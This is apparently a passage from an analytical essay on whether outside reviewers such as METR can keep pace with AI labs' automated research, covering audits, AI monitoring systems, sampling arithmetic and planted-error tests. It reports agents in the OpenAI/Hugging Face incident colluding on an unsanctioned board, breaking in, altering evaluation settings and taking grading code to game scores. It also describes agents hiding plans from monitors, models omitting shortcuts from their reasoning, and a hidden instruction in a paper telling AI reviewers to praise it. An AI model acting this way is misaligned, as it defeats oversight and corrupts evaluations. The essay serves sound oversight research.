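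METR had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, with less information. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and vague questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself, a possibility METR investigated later in the year.

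METR would probably have disagreed with the February conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because evidence that emerged after the model's release suggested the model could not automate research in important fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. In February, then, METR mostly found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning, whereas in August it could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company believed.

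Outsiders can still learn something from published figures. In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much coding agents had increased researchers' output, using Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good as the old and tried several economic models, all of which implied that the agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. The estimate was a useful early sign, but it could not establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster.

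### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's shortest inquiry followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

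This audit was retrospective, which gave it an advantage over the pilot. In March, METR had to ask in general terms what agents might do, but by August it knew which agents had misbehaved and could investigate why. The reasons are relevant to research agents because they also work towards a score, and an agent that learns how the scoring works can raise its score without doing better research.

OpenAI also reported that on 19 July, five agents gained access to its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A reviewer who later received only the scores from such an evaluation could have drawn the wrong conclusion, however carefully they read them.

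### Testing Apollo's argument

Apollo Research was right that a test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. METR had made a similar argument in a January 2025 post, listed in its *Updates*, on why testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage risk.

But a test of a finished model might still reveal the tendency behind the attack in time to prevent the next one, though only if it reproduced the conditions that mattered. Testing agents one at a time, even early in development, would not show how hundreds of them behave when they find a way to communicate, so the design of the test matters as well as its timing.

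The incident is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have succeeded. OpenAI's engineers had at least as much access as an embedded evaluator would have, yet they took from May to July to understand the earlier unauthorised activity. Like the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, they saw warning signs and did not recognise them. An outsider might have been more suspicious or accepted the engineers' explanation.

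OpenAI took part in the pilot four months before the break-in, and METR warned that agents were already willing to exceed their instructions and that the danger would soon grow. The warning was right, but it was too general to show which evaluation OpenAI should stop. METR tentatively planned its next round for late 2026, so an assessment on that schedule would have missed the incident.

A narrower review might have helped more. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, each sent one person to test the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents for three weeks. They found new vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, though METR has not verified this. If someone had done this work in the spring, OpenAI could have strengthened its monitoring before the attack, but METR's public summary does not establish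 whether these vulnerabilities played any part in it.

### How close the reviewers came to safety research

None of these assessments followed a piece of safety research and checked its result as researchers or AI systems produced it.

| Assessment | What METR examined | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies | Internal agents and the systems monitoring them | During one month of use |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | How fast models were improving, and why | Over 11 weeks while the research continued |
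| August risk report | Anthropic's argument that the risk was low | After the period it covered |
| Hugging Face break-in | The agents' conduct and reasoning | After the incident |

The assessment of research at Anthropic came closest to concurrent review, but METR measured the speed of the work, not whether its results were true. A company could double its pace and produce twice as many false results, and the index would reveal them only if they made models perform worse on tests.

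The tests of monitoring systems came closest to checking safety research itself. Monitoring is a product of such research, and in each test an outsider examined whether it worked as the company believed. The test at Anthropic took about three person-weeks and the one at OpenAI about six, compared with roughly 28 for the study of research speed. In both tests, the reviewers found specific faults that the company could fix. However, both companies were already using these systems, so the reviewers were auditing finished work.

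A reviewer could examine a new alignment method in the same way before a company adopts it. To check the 2,400 training examples that repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the reviewer would train another model on them, continue training that model on unrelated tasks, and test it for faults that the AI researcher had not been asked to reduce. Three weeks is a short time for a human reviewer to do this, but the AI produced the examples in only 60 hours.

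## Whether reviewers can keep pace with automated research

Three weeks is a reasonable time for a review if a company produces a few important results a year, but not if it produces hundreds a week. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed figures on how much of the research their agents now do, but these cover AI research in general.

### How much research the agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks had changed by October, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

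How often AI agents succeed depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A reviewer could use such figures to decide where to look first, but they are less useful for finding cases where an agent only appears to have finished, a problem METR had already seen in its pilot.

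In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. Emberson calculates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use at these prices has recently been doubling roughly every month. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so a reviewer following one researcher's agents would have about 46 hours of their work to read every day.

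Running time and spending measure activity, and some of that activity produces little of value. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop". But reviewers still have to spend time on poor work to find out it is poor.

Anthropic used a different method, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sampled about 15,000 of its own research and development tasks from July and rated how far AI had automated each kind. Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude also studied how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so the figure depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own role.

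### How long people take to check it

Mathematicians have had the most practice at checking AI research in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI estimated that each result took only as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

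The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts the same day and made further fixes later in the month. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that the error had spread and expected people to find more.

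OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 manuscripts on the first day, about 2.4% of the total. This isn't an error rate, because some revisions only clarified a statement or updated a citation, and no one could have read everything in one day. The changes and withdrawals do show how one flaw can compromise later results before an outsider can object.

According to The Rundown AI, the release included formal versions of many of the proofs. A mathematician or an AI writes a formal proof in a programming language such as Lean, so that a small, trusted program can verify every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version might contain errors. Checking half of the 722 manuscripts by hand, at 20 hours each, would take one mathematician about four working years.

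A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but a person still has to compare the theorem with what the company said about it. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes how 10,000 agents produced a proof about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI then published the paper and a Lean version, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the claim in these was narrower than the one OpenAI had first announced.

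### Why safety research has no such checker

If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work. Nobody needs to read all of it to check a proof, because the failed attempts don't affect whether the proof is correct. Failed attempts do matter in an experiment, because a method that ranked first out of 50 may have done so by luck.

Most safety claims are about how a particular model will behave, such as the claim that 2,400 training examples make a model less deceptive. No axioms define deception, and no proof connects a test score to how the model will behave a year later with millions of users. A reviewer has to judge whether the test measures the right thing and whether the result will hold for other models, and can be wrong about both.

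Computers can still check parts of the work. A program can confirm that the code runs, that the numbers in a report match those in the logs, and that no test question appeared in the training data. AI systems have also become good at reproducing results. Anthropic describes a benchmark in which an AI receives a published paper's materials and must rerun everything to see whether the results match. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

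This kind of reproduction would save an embedded reviewer a lot of work. An AI could rerun the experiment on the 2,400 examples overnight and check whether the score was reported honestly. But the rerun would produce the same score even if the auditing tool had a flaw that made every model look better than it was.

### What six reviewers can cover

METR and Apollo each assigned six people to a company. Suppose six reviewers each have 30 hours a week left to examine results after meetings and report-writing, and each result takes four hours. Their *review capacity*, the amount of work they can examine to a given standard in a given time, is 6 × 30 / 4 = 45 results a week.

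| Results produced each week | Coverage | Chance of missing a particular flawed result | Unexamined results after 12 weeks | Reviewers needed to examine everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 55% | 660 | 14 |
| 200 | 22.5% | 77.5% | 1,860 | 27 |
| 800 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 9,060 | 107 |

The third column assumes that reviewers pick results at random and recognise every flaw in the results they examine. If output doubled every month, as agent use at OpenAI recently has, a programme producing 100 results a week would be producing 800 a week after three months.

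Four hours is also short compared with METR's test of the monitoring at Anthropic, which took about three person-weeks. At that depth, six people could examine two results a week, or 2% of 100. Any coverage figure therefore needs to come with the standard of examination, since reviewers can always raise coverage by reading faster.

**Random sampling** works better than the table suggests for estimating how much of the work is flawed. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of results examined, so a sample of 45 is almost as informative about 800 results as about 200. But if reviewers find no flaws in a sample of 45 from 800 results, as many as 50 of the 800 could still be flawed, at 95% confidence.

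Random sampling can also catch a mistake that an AI makes repeatedly. If 16 of the 800 results (2%) contain the same mistake, a random sample of 45 will miss all 16 about 39% of the time. If the mistake keeps appearing at that rate, the chance of missing it four weeks in a row is only about 2%. Random sampling will probably never catch a flaw that appears in a single result.

Sampling by risk is better at finding individual flaws. Suppose reviewers can identify the riskiest 10% of results, and that these contain 60% of the flaws. If they examined 45 of those 80 results, they would find an average of 5.4 flaws a week, compared with 0.9 from a random sample. However, they would never look at the other 90%, and an AI that learned how they chose could make its results look safe. If they spent ten of the 45 examinations on random results from that 90%, they would find about one fewer flaw a week,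 but they could notice if their idea of risk was wrong.

AI can help by making each examination faster or by choosing what people examine. In the table below, "AI assistance" cuts each examination from four hours to one. In the last row, an AI instead screens all 800 results. It catches 80% of the flaws but also flags 5% of the sound results, so people receive 52 flagged results but have time to examine only 45.

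| Method, with 800 results of which 16 are flawed | Results people examine | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 45 | 0.9 |
| Sample by risk | 45 | 5.4 |
| Random sample with AI assistance | 180 | 3.6 |
| Sample by risk with AI assistance | 180 | 10.5 |
| AI screens everything first | 45 | 11.1 |

The rows with AI assistance assume that a one-hour examination is as reliable as a four-hour one, which is optimistic. If reviewers sample at random, working four times as fast still lets them find more flaws unless the speed makes them miss more than three quarters of the flaws in the work they examine. If they sample by risk, missing about half would cancel the gain.

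Screening depends more on the false alarm rate. If the AI flags 10% of sound results instead of 5%, people receive about 91 flagged results, can examine only 45, and find 6.3 flaws instead of 11.1. If it flags only 1%, they find all 12.8 flaws it caught and have time to examine 24 more results. They should use that time on results the AI passed, because otherwise nobody will learn which flaws it misses.

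### Experiments with AI reviewers

AI reviewers do well on narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether the papers in a reference list exist. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, using AI to distinguish invented references from real ones that were formatted unusually. Retraction Watch's news roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. People spending five minutes on each paper would have needed about 100 working years to do the same check.

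Companies already use AI monitors to read transcripts of what their agents did. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. At ten minutes each, one person could read those 50 in about eight hours, but reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

This saves people a great deal of time, but it doesn't show how many harmful transcripts go unread. To find out, OpenAI and Anthropic use *synthetic attacks*, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that the published results are not enough for an outsider to judge either company's system.

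Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of them reach a person. The second number may be lower because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but employees may have noticed only the obvious cases, so this doesn't show that the monitor catches subtler ones.

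A company could truthfully report that its monitors flag 90% of attacks even if the whole system catches far fewer, because later steps can miss attacks that the monitors flagged. If the filters pass on half of the flagged attacks and human reviewers recognise 80% of those they receive, the system catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of all attacks.

The choice of monitor also affects the result. METR (2026) gave agents a software task and a second, hidden one, then asked another model to judge from the agents' actions whether they were pursuing something extra. Accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. A company that uses an older, cheaper model to check its newest one should therefore test that exact pair, and retest it after every upgrade.

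Monitors usually look for misconduct, and an honest mistake in a research result can be harder to recognise. OpenAI's researchers complained that AI models have poor research judgement, which would probably make them worse reviewers too. A model that cannot tell which finding matters may spend its effort on the wrong one. When it reviews research by a copy of itself or a closely related model, it may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

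Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of flaws, but if they miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% get through. In the example of 800 results, about two flaws would get through every three weeks in the first case and about ten in the second. A company can choose reviewers from different developers, but it would still have to measure how far their mistakes overlap, because models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

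Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures. The instruction, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, was for any AI reading it to give a favourable review. The publisher retracted the paper. In automated research, the author is an AI, and the reviewer has to read its notes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI systems occasionally tried to disguise forbidden plans from an automated reviewer.

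### Written reasoning as evidence

Embedded reviewers often ask for a model's raw reasoning, because it may reveal what the model was trying to do. It is also quicker to read than thousands of lines of code. But a mistake in training can make the reasoning misleading.

Suppose a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts during training and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model can then avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. If it takes as many shortcuts as before but mentions 40 of every 100 instead of 90, a reviewer who read only the reasoning would conclude that the problem had more than halved.

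A company might make this mistake without noticing, so an embedded reviewer should ask how the company trained the model before relying on what the model writes, and should examine the training records where possible. In its pilot, METR had to rely on the companies' own accounts of their training.

Reviewers can also compare the model's stated reasoning with what it did. If a model writes that it tested a method on new data, the logs should show which files it opened. This takes longer than reading the explanation, so the six reviewers in the example might no longer be able to review a result in four hours. An AI reviewer could make the comparison faster, but it would need logs that the first model could not alter.

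### Signs that review is falling behind

Five measures together would let an outsider judge whether reviewers are keeping up.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Results examined to the stated standard, divided by all results | It falls as output grows |
| Detection lag | Time from the flaw arising to its discovery | It is longer than the company waits before using a result |
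| Backlog | Reviewer-weeks needed for the results still waiting | It grows month after month |
| Planted errors found | Share of deliberately inserted flaws that a person confirms | It falls, or is high only for obvious flaws |
| Time from finding to action | Days until the company corrects or stops using the result | It grows, or nobody records it |

GovAI recommends that companies that monitor agents report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the detection figures mean little.

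These recommendations concern sabotage and other misconduct by agents, but they can be adapted to research results. Someone outside the review could insert results with known flaws among the real ones, such as a project where test data leaked into training or where the report left out 30 failed attempts. If the reviewers found 16 of 20 planted flaws, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. The exercise would therefore have to continue for months to reveal a gradual decline.

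Planted flaws also help estimate how many real flaws reviewers miss. If reviewers find 80% of the planted flaws and 12 real ones in the same results, there were probably about 15 real flaws, and they missed three. This works only if the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. People can only plant kinds of flaws they have already thought of, so the estimate of missed flaws will usually be too low.

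Measuring coverage and backlog requires defining which results count. An agent may try 50 small variations in a day, and reviewers don't need to examine each one fully. If the company decides which results count, it could raise its measured coverage by reclassifying some as minor. The embedded reviewers should make that decision, or at least publish how the definition has changed.

Published reviews give a rough idea of present delays. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version it reviewed. METR completed its review of the research section of a February risk report on 8 May, at least nine weeks after the report. For the August risk report, the gap was 16 weeks, measured from the end of the period the report covered. An AI system could finish 11 consecutive 60-hour projects in the shortest of these intervals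 and 44 in the longest.

Those intervals include time for writing, discussion with the company and redactions, so METR may have found the main problems much earlier. Detection lag should therefore be measured up to the day a reviewer notices a flaw, with the publication date recorded separately, because the company can act on a private warning long before the public reads about it.

GovAI's recommendations stop at detection and escalation, but a company might still do nothing about the problems it finds. In the audit of biomedical references, for example, R&D World reports that only 1.6% of the flagged papers had been retracted or corrected. None of the retractions were for fake citations, and the corrections did not address them. AI had made the search fast, but editors still had to investigate each case, and most apparently had not. If an AI company automated its reviews without giving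 anyone time to act on them, it could build up a similar backlog of unresolved findings.

Anthropic already publishes some figures, including how often its monitors block an agent's action before the agent carries it out. In August they blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 20,000 actions. A fall in this rate could mean that the agents had improved or that the monitors had got worse, and only planted attacks would distinguish the two. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to have embedded evaluators follow these figures too. The evaluators could run the planted attacks themselves, without telling the staff who operate the monitors.

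### Slowing research or speeding up review

If reviewers can't keep up, a company can produce results more slowly or check them faster. Several people who run AI research now favour slowing down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

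Companies can stop when they want to. After its agents broke into its own research systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of computing allocation by 59%, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). But when a review backlog grows gradually, managers have no such obvious moment to stop, and their competitors may carry on.

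The main argument for slowing down is that it gives people time to understand what they are relying on. No amount of automated checking would give them that understanding if the checkers shared the researchers' mistakes. But a programme with 800 results a week would have to give up 94% of them to match production to six reviewers. If those results were about safety, the company might release its next model with weaker protection than it could have had. The delay would be especially harmful if work on model capabilities continued at full speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so safety research may need to speed up too.

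Hiring more reviewers would partly solve the problem. The 107 reviewers needed for 800 results would be a small addition to a company with thousands of employees, but METR has only about 35 staff. Outside organisations would have to grow very quickly, and they would need 214 reviewers a month later if output doubled again.

Automated review can grow as fast as the research. A tenth of the median OpenAI researcher's daily $2,400 would pay for 60 hours of automated work at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated, or about an hour and a half of an experienced human's time at $150 an hour, so cost is a weak excuse for leaving results unchecked. Establishing that the automated reviewer is reliable is harder. To do that, a company needs planted errors, random checks by people and some experience of how the reviewer fails.

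For most results, automated review is the better choice. An AI can screen everything, rerun the experiments and count the attempts, and a missed flaw in a minor result will usually do little harm. The case for slowing down is much stronger when a company is about to use a result to train a new model or as evidence that a model is safe. If 5% of the 800 weekly results reach that point, examining them uses 40 of the 45 examinations reviewers can do each week, which leaves five for random checks.

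Researchers could then explore as fast as they liked, but the company would adopt new methods no faster than people could examine them. If output doubled again, there would be 80 results a week and reviewers could examine only 45, so the company would have to adopt fewer of them or pay for more reviewers. It would also have a commercial reason to keep clear records and answer reviewers' questions quickly, because saving them time would let it use its own research sooner.
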